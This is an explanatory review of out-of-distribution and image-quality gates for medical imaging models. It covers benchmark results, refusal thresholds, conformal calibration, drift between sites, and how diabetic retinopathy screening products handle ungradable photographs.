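If developers can collect examples of unsuitable inputs, they can train an ordinary two-way classifier. The simplest version uses the main model's features and calculates

probability of being unsuitable = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. Cao and colleagues compared this classifier with more elaborate methods on frontal and lateral chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and slides of lymph node tissue, and it had the best average accuracy. They also tested it on kinds of unsuitable images that were not in its training data. In the test with unrelated images, for example, it was trained on 3 of 14 groups and tested on the other 11.

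A classifier trained on examples of unsuitable inputs works best when the unsuitable inputs it receives in use resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" trained on pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but it often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

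Developers sometimes use the examples to retrain the main model so that it gives low-confidence predictions on strange inputs. When Li and colleagues did this, the main model's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. A separate classifier avoids this drop in accuracy because it leaves the main model unchanged.

### Results on medical images

OOD detectors do well on inputs that have nothing to do with the task. Such inputs do turn up in practice. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions chest X-rays and photographs of the outside of the eye that end up among retinal images. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports a gate with 99% accuracy, but the test used only 50 brain MRI scans and 50 photographs, X-rays and other images that look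 nothing like a brain scan. It didn't include brain CT scans or damaged MRI scans, which would have been harder to catch.

Researchers call such easy cases "far-OOD" and those closer to the training data "near-OOD". Correctly taken images of diseases absent from the training data are near-OOD. The failure that Cao and colleagues found on frontal chest X-rays of this kind also appeared on lateral ones.

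Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, built a larger test from 14 datasets and compared 24 methods that developers can add to a finished model. It has three parts, each with its own main model:

- **Tumour cells.** The main model looks for dividing cells in tissue slides. The near-OOD slides come from other cancers, some of them in dogs, and the far-OOD images show cervical and breast cells prepared with other stains.
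- **Surgery.** The main model names the instrument in a frame from a gallbladder operation. The near-OOD frames show instruments in other operations or other gallbladder videos, and the far-OOD images show bowel polyps and cataract surgery.
- **Brain scans.** The main model separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on one type of MRI scan. The near-OOD scans show strokes or tumours, or are CT scans, and the far-OOD scans show the heart or abdomen.

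The table gives the AUROC for six of the methods.

| Method | Cells, near | Cells, far | Surgery, near | Surgery, far | Brain, near | Brain, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
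| ViM (features and outputs combined) | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate foreign images as more familiar than the familiar ones. In the surgery test, when the main model labelled a frame "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on foreign frames from robotic kidney operations on pigs. It seems to have used "grasper" for any instrument that did not clearly belong to another class.

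Gutbrod and colleagues call the scores in the last row potentially misleading. Early layers of a network respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, so a method that uses them can easily detect a different scanner or stain. The method's performance dropped sharply on slides of a different tumour from the same scanner and institution. It also needs examples of foreign images to set the weight of each layer. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the settings of all the methods on a separate part of the near-OOD data, so a clinic that cannot predict which unsuitable inputs it will receive should expect worse results.

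Rankings on everyday photographs did not predict the results of these tests well. Output-based methods tend to do better on ImageNet, but feature-based methods did better on the medical images. ViM came closest to doing well on both, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on the near-OOD medical images and 0.72 on ImageNet. But at a threshold that admitted 95% of familiar medical images, ViM would also have admitted about 49% of the near-OOD ones. Cao and colleagues found a similar reversal in 2020, when their best methods were almost the opposite of those in an earlier comparison on everyday photographs.

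Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and that medical models usually have fewer classes, which may make their features easier to compare. Results in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) fit the idea about classes. On small CT images of 11 abdominal organs, confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 and the Mahalanobis distance, which compares features, had 0.65. On brain scans that the main model sorted into two types of tumour, confidence had 0.47 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.81. The two tests differed in other ways too, so the number of classes may not fully explain the reversal. The organ results also show that feature-based methods are not always better for medical images.

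Lotfi and colleagues' detector is a normalizing flow that models the main model's features instead of the pixels, which makes it less sensitive to plain backgrounds. It beat ten other methods in both tests, with an AUROC of 0.94 on the organ images and 0.85 on the brain scans. The brain results vary greatly across the test's five kinds of foreign scan.

| What differs from the training scans | Average AUROC | Examples |
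|---|---|---|
| Organ | 1.00 | Abdomen 1.00, lower spine 1.00 |
| Type of scan | 0.94 | CT 0.99, another type of MRI 0.88 |
| Image faults, added artificially | 0.91 | Movement 1.00, low resolution 0.62 |
| Patient group | 0.70 | Children 0.81, patients in sub-Saharan Africa 0.60 |
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | Healthy adults 0.63, stroke 0.59 |

The main model can only output one of two types of brain tumour, so it would give a tumour label to any healthy brain scan that the gate admitted. A stricter threshold would catch more of these scans, but to catch 95% of all foreign scans, the gate would have to refuse 68% of the suitable ones.

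The most encouraging results on unseen diseases come from a gate trained on some labelled examples. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, describe RF-Deep, a gate for a program that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. The program runs first and marks anything that looks like a tumour. RF-Deep then takes the program's features from four blocks of the scan around the marked areas and passes them to a random forest, which averages the results of 1,000 decision trees. It can be trained on as few as 40 labelled scans, 20 of lung cancer and 20 of something else. RF-Deep can check only what the program has marked, but leaving out the rest of the chest makes small differences easier to detect.

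| Foreign scans | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Chest scans without COVID-19 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Kidney cancer | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Healthy pancreas | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| COVID-19 (not used in training) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Breast cancer (not used in training) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

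The Mahalanobis score used the same features as RF-Deep but no foreign examples, which suggests that RF-Deep did better because of those examples and its more flexible classifier. The features also mattered, because a random forest with the same examples but hand-designed measurements of texture and shape had an AUROC of only 0.89 for blood clots and 0.91 for chest scans without COVID-19.

For the first four rows, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained a separate forest on each kind of foreign scan. They recommend averaging the forests, because a clinic won't know which kind to expect. Averaging lowered the AUROC only slightly, to 0.94 for blood clots and 0.93 for the scans without COVID-19. The last two rows use this average, and they are the best evidence that the gate can recognise diseases missing from its examples. However, the lung cancer scans and the foreign scans came from different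 collections, so some of the success may come from differences in how hospitals made the scans.

RF-Deep also performed poorly when the program marked only a small region. Among scans with marked regions of up to 4.3 cubic centimetres, the averaged forests wrongly admitted 69% of those with blood clots and 64% of those with COVID-19. This is a serious weakness, since a small patch of inflammation could easily be mistaken for an early tumour.

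### Whether unfamiliarity is the right target

All these tests score a gate on how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong goal, because users want protection from wrong answers. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, so a perfect gate would admit exactly those inputs, whether familiar or not.

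One example is a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Its accuracy is 93.7% on the original photographs, 80.4% after one increase in brightness, and 37.9% after a much larger one. There is no obvious point at which a brightened photograph starts to count as unlike the training data.

Suppose a gate receives 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 with the smaller increase in brightness, and detects the brightened ones perfectly. Its AUROC for unfamiliarity is 1, but the network would have labeled 804 of the 1,000 rejected photographs correctly. The gate also admits the 63 original photographs that the network mislabels, so it catches only 196 of the 259 errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data, and concluded that OOD results can give a false impression of safety and fail to identify the detector that catches errors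 best.

Later research on safety monitors has adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown* (2024) calls a monitor good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft landing, repeats that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. Li and colleagues add that hospitals often want a model to handle images that are noisy or come from a new scanner, and a gate that rejects all such images prevents this.

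The main reply is that a gate also restricts the model to the conditions under which it was tested and approved. Cao and colleagues say that a safe diagnostic system should withhold a diagnosis on cases outside its "validated expertise". According to MedTech Dive, draft FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers make sure their validation data sufficiently represent the device's intended population. A clinic has no good reason to rely on a model tested only on adults to diagnose a child, even if the model's answer turns out to be right.

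In aviation, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) separates checking whether an input belongs to the planned operating environment from checking the model's outputs and internal features.

The reply is strongest for diseases the model has no label for. Guérin and colleagues accept that the model cannot be right in this case, so refusing every unfamiliar input loses no correct answers. The reply is weaker for a patient in the approved group whose scan looks unusual. The approval covers that patient, so refusing the scan requires some evidence that the model does worse on such scans.

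The approved scope also differs from the training data. A manufacturer may have tested a device on a new camera without retraining its model, and a gate that measured distance from the training images could refuse photographs that the approval covers. Developers would therefore do better to measure separately how often the gate refuses inputs outside the approved use and how many of the main model's errors it catches within that use.

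### Comparing each patient's image with the training data

A recent US policy proposal would give doctors a score for how similar each patient is to a device's training data. Coleman (2026) calls this Digital Similarity Analysis in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank. Coleman is concerned that a device may fail on a patient whose images are unusual even if its training data include many people of the same age, sex and race. A demographic summary of the data would not reveal this risk or the effects of a different scanner or a technician's technique.

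Under the proposal, a hospital would upload the patient's image before using the device. Software run by the manufacturer or an outside company would compare it with the images used to train and test the device, without showing those images to the hospital. The result would combine four measurements:

- the image's similarity to the training data as a whole
- the percentage of training images that are very similar to it
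- its similarity to the testing data as a whole
- its similarity to the closest single testing image

The testing data would matter more, because they are the evidence that the device works. If the image were very different, the software would alert the doctor but would not block the image. The doctor could then decide not to use the device, ask for an additional check of its result, or use it but trust the answer less.

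Coleman suggests using existing image-comparison methods instead of the device's own features, because manufacturers treat those features as trade secrets. One method compares brightness and contrast, another matches local details regardless of their size and rotation, and a third, the Fréchet Radiomic Distance, compares measurements designed for radiology.

Coleman reports no test of the system, describes it as a hypothesis, and says that researchers still need to establish the thresholds by experiment. The paper proposes a trial in the Veterans Health Administration, which has 1,380 health care facilities. It also cites a study of 903 FDA-approved AI devices, which found that only about half had reported clinical performance studies at the time of approval. That finding is a reason to want more checks, but it does not show that this check would work.

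Similarity in basic visual properties would probably reveal a wrong body part or a very different scanner, since methods that use simple features did well on such cases in OOD detection tests by Gutbrod and colleagues. Unseen diseases would be much harder to detect. Comparing raw images with their nearest neighbours, which is close to what Coleman proposes, was among the methods that did not reliably beat chance on unseen chest conditions in tests by Cao and colleagues. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also say that distances based on radiology measurements can separate whole datasets but have difficulty with single scans, and the software would have only one scan for each patient.

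Coleman accepts that an unusual image does not mean the device will fail, which is close to Guérin and colleagues' objection. The proposed score could better address that objection by using the device's results on the testing images. If a patient's image closely resembled several testing images that the device got wrong, that resemblance would still count as reassuring under the four measurements. The Veterans Health Administration trial could examine this by running the device on every image, including those with low similarity, and comparing the error rates.

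## Setting the refusal threshold

Someone has to choose a cutoff before a gatekeeper's scores can be used to refuse inputs. If higher scores mean more suspicious inputs, lowering the cutoff catches more unsuitable inputs but also refuses more suitable ones.

*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off on a gate that screens chest X-rays submitted to a research collection. The gate looks for AI-generated images passed off as records of real patients. It protects a collection rather than a diagnostic model, but its cutoff works the same way. The three cutoffs in the table are meant to refuse 1%, 5% and 10% of genuine X-rays. The last two columns apply the measured rates to 1,000 submissions, 10 of them AI-generated.

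| Target for false refusals | Genuine X-rays refused | Generated X-rays caught | Refusals per 1,000 submissions | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 of 2,297 (1.1%) | 4,339 of 5,000 (86.8%) | 20 | 44% |
| 5% | 110 of 2,297 (4.8%) | 4,677 of 5,000 (93.5%) | 57 | 16% |
| 10% | 200 of 2,297 (8.7%) | 4,780 of 5,000 (95.6%) | 96 | 10% |

Raising the target from 1% to 5% adds about 55 refusals for each extra generated X-ray caught, and raising it from 5% to 10% adds about 190.

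### The cost rule

Whether 55 refusals are worth one catch depends on what each outcome costs. Let p be the probability that an input with a given score is unsuitable, H the harm done if the main model answers an unsuitable input, and C the cost of the fallback, such as a retake or a human reader. If we ignore the main model's mistakes on suitable inputs, the expected harm of answering is p × H. The gate should therefore refuse when

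p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H

If a wrong answer on an unreadable photograph does 50 times as much harm as a retake, the gate should refuse any photograph with more than a 2% chance of being unreadable. In the X-ray example, the 5% target is better than the 1% target only if admitting a generated X-ray does at least 55 times as much harm as one extra check.

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues trace this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, who applied it to a classifier's own errors. In a two-class example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for withholding an answer, so the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for withholding vary from input to input. A clinic could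 therefore use a stricter gate while the patient is still at the camera than after they have gone home.

Developers often choose a cutoff without estimating the consequences of each kind of error. According to *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the usual cutoff in OOD detection accepts a fixed share of familiar inputs, such as 95%. This makes methods easy to compare, but the figure isn't based on the needs of any particular clinic. Wei and colleagues came closer to weighing the consequences when they set the uncertainty cutoff in their glaucoma system. They tried a range of values on a validation set and looked for a balance between accuracy and the number of patients referred for manual examination.

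### When unsuitable inputs are rare

Suppose that 1% of 1,000 inputs are unsuitable, and that a gate catches 95% of them and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. It correctly refuses 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 inputs and wrongly refuses 0.05 × 990 = 49.5. That makes 59 refusals, of which only 16% are correct. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are unsuitable, s the share of those that the gate catches, and f the false refusal rate, then

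share of refusals that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In this example, the false refusal rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the refusals to be correct.

A gate with a very high AUROC can still have this problem. AUROC measures how often the gate ranks an unsuitable input above a suitable one, so it does not depend on how rare unsuitable inputs are. It is also the area under a curve that plots the share of unsuitable inputs caught against the false refusal rate, from 0% to 100%. False refusal rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to that area, so a gate that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

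*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated faces with a combination of several. The single detector had an AUROC of 0.996 and the combination 0.990, and each was right on 94.7% of 2,000 photographs, half of them generated. But the single detector wrongly flagged 7 of the 1,000 real faces, while the combination wrongly flagged 66. If 1% of the photographs were generated, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the combination's.

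*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) reports the false refusal rate at the cutoff that catches 95% of unsuitable inputs, because a deployed detector works at a single cutoff. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision–recall curve when unsuitable inputs are rare. This measure depends on the mix of inputs, because precision is the share of refusals that are correct.

A low share of correct refusals is hardest to justify when refused inputs are lost. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) describes a chain of gates for a program that recognises architectural styles in photographs of monuments. With cautious cutoffs, the chain refused about 24% of monuments in styles the program could recognise.

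### Conformal calibration

Unsuitable inputs are often too rare or too varied to collect in advance. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that choosing a trade-off between the two errors would require known examples of them, whereas suitable inputs alone are enough to set the false refusal rate. Conformal calibration does this with a statistical guarantee. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version:

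1. Divide a collection of suitable inputs into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Build the score without using the calibration set.
3. Calculate the score of each of the n calibration inputs.
4. For a new input, count the calibration inputs that score at least as high, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (n + 1). (This p is a rank, not the probability in the cost rule.)
5. Refuse the input if p is no larger than the chosen false refusal rate, α.

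Shahriyar and colleagues set their cutoffs this way, with 3,000 genuine X-rays for calibration. At α = 5%, the gate refuses a new X-ray if no more than 149 of the 3,000 score at least as high, because the p-value is then at most 150/3,001, just under 0.05. A 5% target requires at least 19 calibration inputs. With 18, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, so the gate would never refuse anything.

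The gate will refuse a suitable input with a probability of at most α if the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. If a new genuine X-ray comes from the same source as the 3,000, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 3,001. Its chance of landing in the top 150 is therefore at most 150/3,001. In the test, the gate refused 4.8% of genuine X-rays from the same collection, close to the target.

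The argument uses only the scores of suitable inputs, so it cannot limit false admissions. A gate that assigned scores at random would satisfy the guarantee at a 5% target by refusing about 5% of suitable inputs, but it would also admit 95% of unsuitable ones. Shahriyar and colleagues built a detector that performed almost this badly, using eight quality ratings from a medical vision-language model. At the 5% target, it refused 1% of genuine X-rays but caught only 2% of the generated ones in the table's test set.

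Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets. A clinic has only one, which may produce a false refusal rate above the target. With 99 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across calibration sets. With 3,000 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.4 points. Bates and colleagues developed a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but it can catch fewer unsuitable inputs.

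The guarantee also does not apply to each group of patients separately. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) explains this limit for particle physics data. If one in six X-rays were taken at the bedside, a gate could meet a 5% overall target by refusing 20% of those and 2% of standard ones. Such differences do occur. Shahriyar and colleagues' separate quality gate, which has no conformal cutoff, passed 83% of genuine X-rays taken in the standard position but only 47.5% of those taken with portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move.

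Conformal calibration can also address the rare-event problem if the gate can judge inputs in batches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and refuses the first k inputs. α limits the expected share of refusals that are wrong, and Bates and colleagues proved that this limit holds on average for conformal p-values. However, the cutoff is much stricter. To refuse 10 of 1,000 inputs with α = 20%, all ten would need p-values of at most 0.002. With 3,000 calibration images, this means that at most five of those images could score as high as any given refused input. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions for inputs arriving one at a time are even more conservative.

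### Why cutoffs fail in new places

Exchangeability can fail when the images come from another hospital. When Shahriyar and colleagues applied the 5% cutoff to 957 genuine X-rays from Indiana University, the gate refused 568 (59.4%). A second detector, which used features from a medical image network, refused 15.9%. The original test did not reveal this difference. The two detectors had refused 110 and 107 of its 2,297 genuine X-rays, and their AUROCs were nearly equal.

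Saving the images as compressed JPEG files had a similar effect. The table shows results for 1,000 genuine and 1,000 generated X-rays.

| Images and cutoff | Genuine refused | Generated caught |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, original cutoff | 4.5% | 95.4% |
| Compressed, original cutoff | 82.0% | 98.7% |
| Compressed, cutoff recalibrated on compressed images | 6.5% | 48.6% |
| Compressed, recalibrated, detector retrained with compressed images | 4.1% | 90.6% |

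Compression raised the scores of genuine X-rays so much that most of them crossed the cutoff. Recalibration corrected this, but compression had also made genuine and generated X-rays harder to tell apart, which no change of cutoff can fix. Only retraining the detector recovered most of the detections lost to compression. A clinic that recalibrated its gate and checked only the false refusal rate would not have noticed that the gate was missing more generated X-rays.

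Smaller changes can also raise the false refusal rate. In the experiments in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors calibrated on training-period data had a false refusal rate 1.94 times the target because familiar inputs had drifted by the time of the test.

### A gate for chest CT pictures

*Quality-Gated CycleGAN with Frequency-Split Composition for Structure-Constrained Contrast-Like Enhancement* (Gill, Choi and Kim, 2026) examines what affects a gate's pass rate. The paper's gate screens slices of chest CT scans that hospitals have exported as ordinary image files. A CT scan records a wide range of densities, but these files have only 256 grey levels. The exporting software therefore picks a range of densities to show, called the display window, and makes everything outside it black or white.

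The gate measures six properties of each slice: the variety of its grey levels, the share of pure black or white pixels, the strength of its edges, the variance of its Laplacian, and two comparisons with the average distribution of grey levels in reference images. It refuses a slice if any measurement passes the cutoff for the most suspicious 2.5% of reference images. Because failing any one of the six tests is enough, the gate refuses 8.6% to 10.8% of its own reference images.

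Gill and colleagues then tested it on 1,824 unmodified slices from a public collection. They converted the slices to pictures once with a wide display window and once with the narrower window and JPEG compression that their own hospital uses. They repeated the test after expanding the calibration set from 11 patients to 41.

| Share of slices passed | Wide window | Hospital's own conversion |
|---|---|---|
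| Original calibration set | 84.2% | 92.9% |
| Expanded calibration set | 68.8% | 85.3% |

All four cells use the same scans. The conversion mattered even more on a smaller collection of scans taken without contrast dye, where the gate passed 80.2% of slices with the hospital's conversion and 31.4% with the wide window.

The choice of calibration patients also had a large effect. Gill and colleagues redrew the original calibration patients at random 1,000 times and reset the cutoffs each time. For the wide-window pictures, the middle 95% of refusal rates ran from 11.5% to 55.0%. Leaving out one influential patient lowered the pass rate from 84.2% to 69.8%. The cutoffs were unreliable for ordinary images near the edge of the reference range, but they were reliable for severe damage. Whichever patients the team drew, the gate refused every slice they had blurred, heavily compressed or reduced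 in resolution.

With the wide window, the gate refused 288 unmodified slices, of which 183 had a distribution of grey levels that did not match the reference. Many of these came from the lower end of the chest, where the abdomen begins and the body fills more of the picture. Others came from scans with a different field of view or smoother image processing. Most refusals of unmodified slices had little to do with damage, and refusal rates had almost no relation to image noise. Gill and colleagues therefore describe the gate as a check on whether pictures follow the local export convention, not a measure of diagnostic quality.

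### Recalibrating at a new site

A new hospital can usually keep the score and reset only the cutoff. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software, for example, can calibrate a finished detector on a new set of suitable inputs. Collecting that set is the difficult part. Its images must be produced with the same scanner settings, export software and compression as the images the gate will receive, and they must cover the full range of patients and body positions. The number of patients matters more than the number of images, because hundreds of slices from one person look alike.

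Someone also has to confirm that the images are suitable, as Gill and colleagues did by comparing their reference pictures with the original scans. Unlabelled images from daily use are not a safe substitute. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that harmless drift and an influx of unsuitable inputs can produce exactly the same stream of unlabelled data, so a gate that recalibrated itself on such a stream could learn to admit the inputs it was meant to refuse.

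The hospital can test the new cutoff on suitable images kept out of the calibration set. Their conformal p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 10% should fall below 0.1. If many more do, the calibration images do not represent the ones now arriving. To check whether the gate still rejects unsuitable images, the hospital also needs images known to be unsuitable, put through the same export process.

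## How often gates fail in diabetic eye screening

Diabetic eye screening provides unusually good evidence about how gates perform. The makers of autonomous products such as IDx-DR have tested them in ordinary clinics with the clinics' usual staff. National programmes also collect millions of photographs. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the English programme held more than 2.2 million appointments in the year to March 2018 and that its staff grade over 12 million images a year. Human graders record "ungradable" as a formal result, so researchers can check a gate's decisions against human judgements of the same images.

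Trials usually report how many patients receive no result, but fewer report how many unreadable photographs get past the gate. A low refusal rate can mean either that the photographs were good or that the gate missed the bad ones.

### The trial behind the first approval

In the trial that led to IDx-DR's approval in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. For part of the trial, they sought out people with high blood sugar to include more serious cases. After IDx-DR gave its output, a professional photographer widened each patient's pupils, photographed a larger area of the retina and took a cross-sectional scan. Three experienced readers graded these images without seeing IDx-DR's output. Patients had this second examination even if IDx-DR had refused their images, so the trial shows how many of the refused patients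 had eye disease.

Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 852 had a reference grading. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of them (96.1%) and none for the other 33. Ten of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy.

The FDA's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, lists 33 refusals and 40 people without a reference grading in one place, but 38 and 35 in another. Both versions add up to 73 exclusions, and the summary does not explain the difference. Ten of the refused patients had the disease, which is 30% of 33 or 26% of 38, compared with about 24% of the patients who received a result. With so few refusals, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to nearly 50%, but there is no sign that refused patients were healthier than the rest.

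The summary also gives a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, the calculation assumes that IDx-DR's output was wrong for everyone who had no reference grading. It does not count refusals as missed cases, as readers might easily think.

The 73 excluded people differed from those in the main analysis mainly in the condition of their lenses. Of the excluded group, 48% had a lens that was clouded or that the readers could not assess, compared with 10% of the analysed group. Black participants made up 47% of the excluded group and 28% of the analysed group. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else gives a p-value of about 0.001. The gate may not be responsible for this gap, since more than half of the exclusions were due to missing reference gradings.

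A smaller study tested whether IDx-DR returns the same result when staff photograph the same person again. Three operators using two cameras photographed 24 people ten times each. The gate rejected 5 of the 240 sets of photographs, and all five came from one person, whose other five sets passed. For a patient near the threshold, rejection can therefore depend on the attempt.

The later version for a handheld camera had a similar refusal rate per patient. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias* describes a trial with 626 participants at eight primary care sites, where the improved system gave a result for 95.8% of participants and 90.6% of eyes. Per eye, its sensitivity was 79.6% and its specificity 88.4%. The handheld camera's pictures have less contrast than the original camera's and show less of the retina, so some signs of disease lay outside the picture. The gate cannot detect this problem if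 the part of the retina in the picture is clear.

This trial did calculate a worst case, in which every refused eye counted as an error and sensitivity fell to 64.5% (220 of 341 diseased eyes). Since 311 diseased eyes had a result, the gate must have refused about 30. The same calculation gives about 68 refused healthy eyes, so roughly 31% of refused eyes were diseased, compared with 29% of eyes that received a result. Refusals do not seem to explain the whole drop from the published 79.6%, because the same counts give a sensitivity of 71% before any refusals are included. The published figure probably includes a statistical adjustment that the worst case leaves out.

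### What US rules require

The approval of IDx-DR created a new category of device in US regulations. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, calls it a "retinal diagnostic software device" and places it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Manufacturers in this category must meet a list of special requirements, several of which concern image quality:

- They must document how the camera hardware affects performance and set minimum specifications for it.
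- They must provide a programme that trains users to take good images, and test how the training affects users' performance.
- Their clinical data must show how much results vary with the user and the camera.
- The label must explain how to obtain good images and warn about anything that makes them worse.

None of these requirements sets a maximum refusal rate, and none explicitly requires a manufacturer to compare its gate with human judgements of quality. The FDA's summary lists operators' failure to provide good enough images as a risk, but the remedies it gives are labelling, training and usability testing, all directed at the operator. Under IDx-DR's label, users should not submit poor images, although the software has a gate to detect them.

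The company's target for its trial was for newly trained operators to obtain four usable photographs from at least 80% of patients. They did so for 96%. But the same gate decided which photographs counted as usable, and a more lenient gate would have produced a higher figure.

### Eight products in English screening

The largest comparison of gates with human graders comes from north-east London. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 companies to submit products for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Eight took part, but the maker of IDx-DR, which was also invited, did not. They ran all eight products on photographs from 201,438 screening visits in 2021 and 2022. None of the companies had used these photographs for training or had access to the human grades.

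The programme would use such a product to decide which visits need a human grader, and nobody would examine the photographs from the other visits. Rudnicka and colleagues counted a visit as flagged if the product found signs of retinopathy, could not assess the images or suffered a technical failure. This suits the intended use, because all three outcomes send the photographs to a person, but the published results therefore do not show directly how often each gate refused an image.

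It is still possible to calculate how many ungradable visits each product flagged. The human graders found no retinopathy at 131,669 visits, mild retinopathy that did not need referral at 39,668, and disease that did need referral at 24,479. The remainder is the number of ungradable visits:

201,438 − 131,669 − 39,668 − 24,479 = 5,622

That is 2.8% of all visits, even though the programme widens every patient's pupils before taking photographs.

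Rudnicka and colleagues give each product's sensitivity both with and without the ungradable visits. The version with them treats an ungradable visit as one that the product should flag. For MONA, a product from a Belgian company, the figures are 75.2% with ungradable visits and 84.2% without:

- With ungradable visits: 75.2% of (24,479 + 5,622) = 22,636 flagged
- Without ungradable visits: 84.2% of 24,479 = 20,611 flagged
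- Difference: 2,025 ungradable visits flagged, or 36% of 5,622

The last two columns of the table show the results of this calculation for all eight products. The published percentages are rounded, so these results could be off by about half a percentage point.

| Product | Visits with no retinopathy flagged | Ungradable visits flagged (derived) | Ungradable visits passed as disease-free (derived) |
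|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 26.4% | 96% | 4% |
| NEC | 61.4% | 84% | 16% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 50.6% | 77% | 23% |
| DRISTi | 38.9% | 65% | 35% |
| OphtAI | 13.2% | 56% | 44% |
| Retmarker | 18.2% | 56% | 44% |
| Remidio | 8.6% | 51% | 49% |
| MONA | 4.3% | 36% | 64% |

EyeArt would have passed about 220 ungradable visits as free of disease, and MONA would have passed about 3,600. Human graders could not rule out disease at these visits, but the patients would have gone home with a negative result that no person had checked.

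The table is not a fair ranking of the gates, however. A product that flags many visits of every kind will also flag many ungradable ones, whether or not it notices that the photographs are poor. NEC's product flagged 61% of the visits at which graders saw no retinopathy at all. Suppose it reported disease just as often on ungradable photographs. Those reports alone would cover 61% of the ungradable visits, and its gate would have to catch only 58% of the rest to reach the total of 84%. In general, if h is the share of healthy visits flagged and u the share of ungradable visits flagged, the gate's own contribution is roughly

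(u − h) / (1 − h)

This gives 95% for EyeArt, 42% for DRISTi and 33% for MONA. The other five fall between 46% and 58%, so they differ much less than they do in the table. These estimates are rough because patients with ungradable photographs may have more disease than healthy patients, which would produce more disease reports, but blur can also hide the signs a product looks for.

Some of the visits passed as disease-free may also have had photographs that the software could read but people could not. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that the human grade is not a perfect standard. Still, this seems unlikely to explain most of the 3,600 visits that MONA passed.

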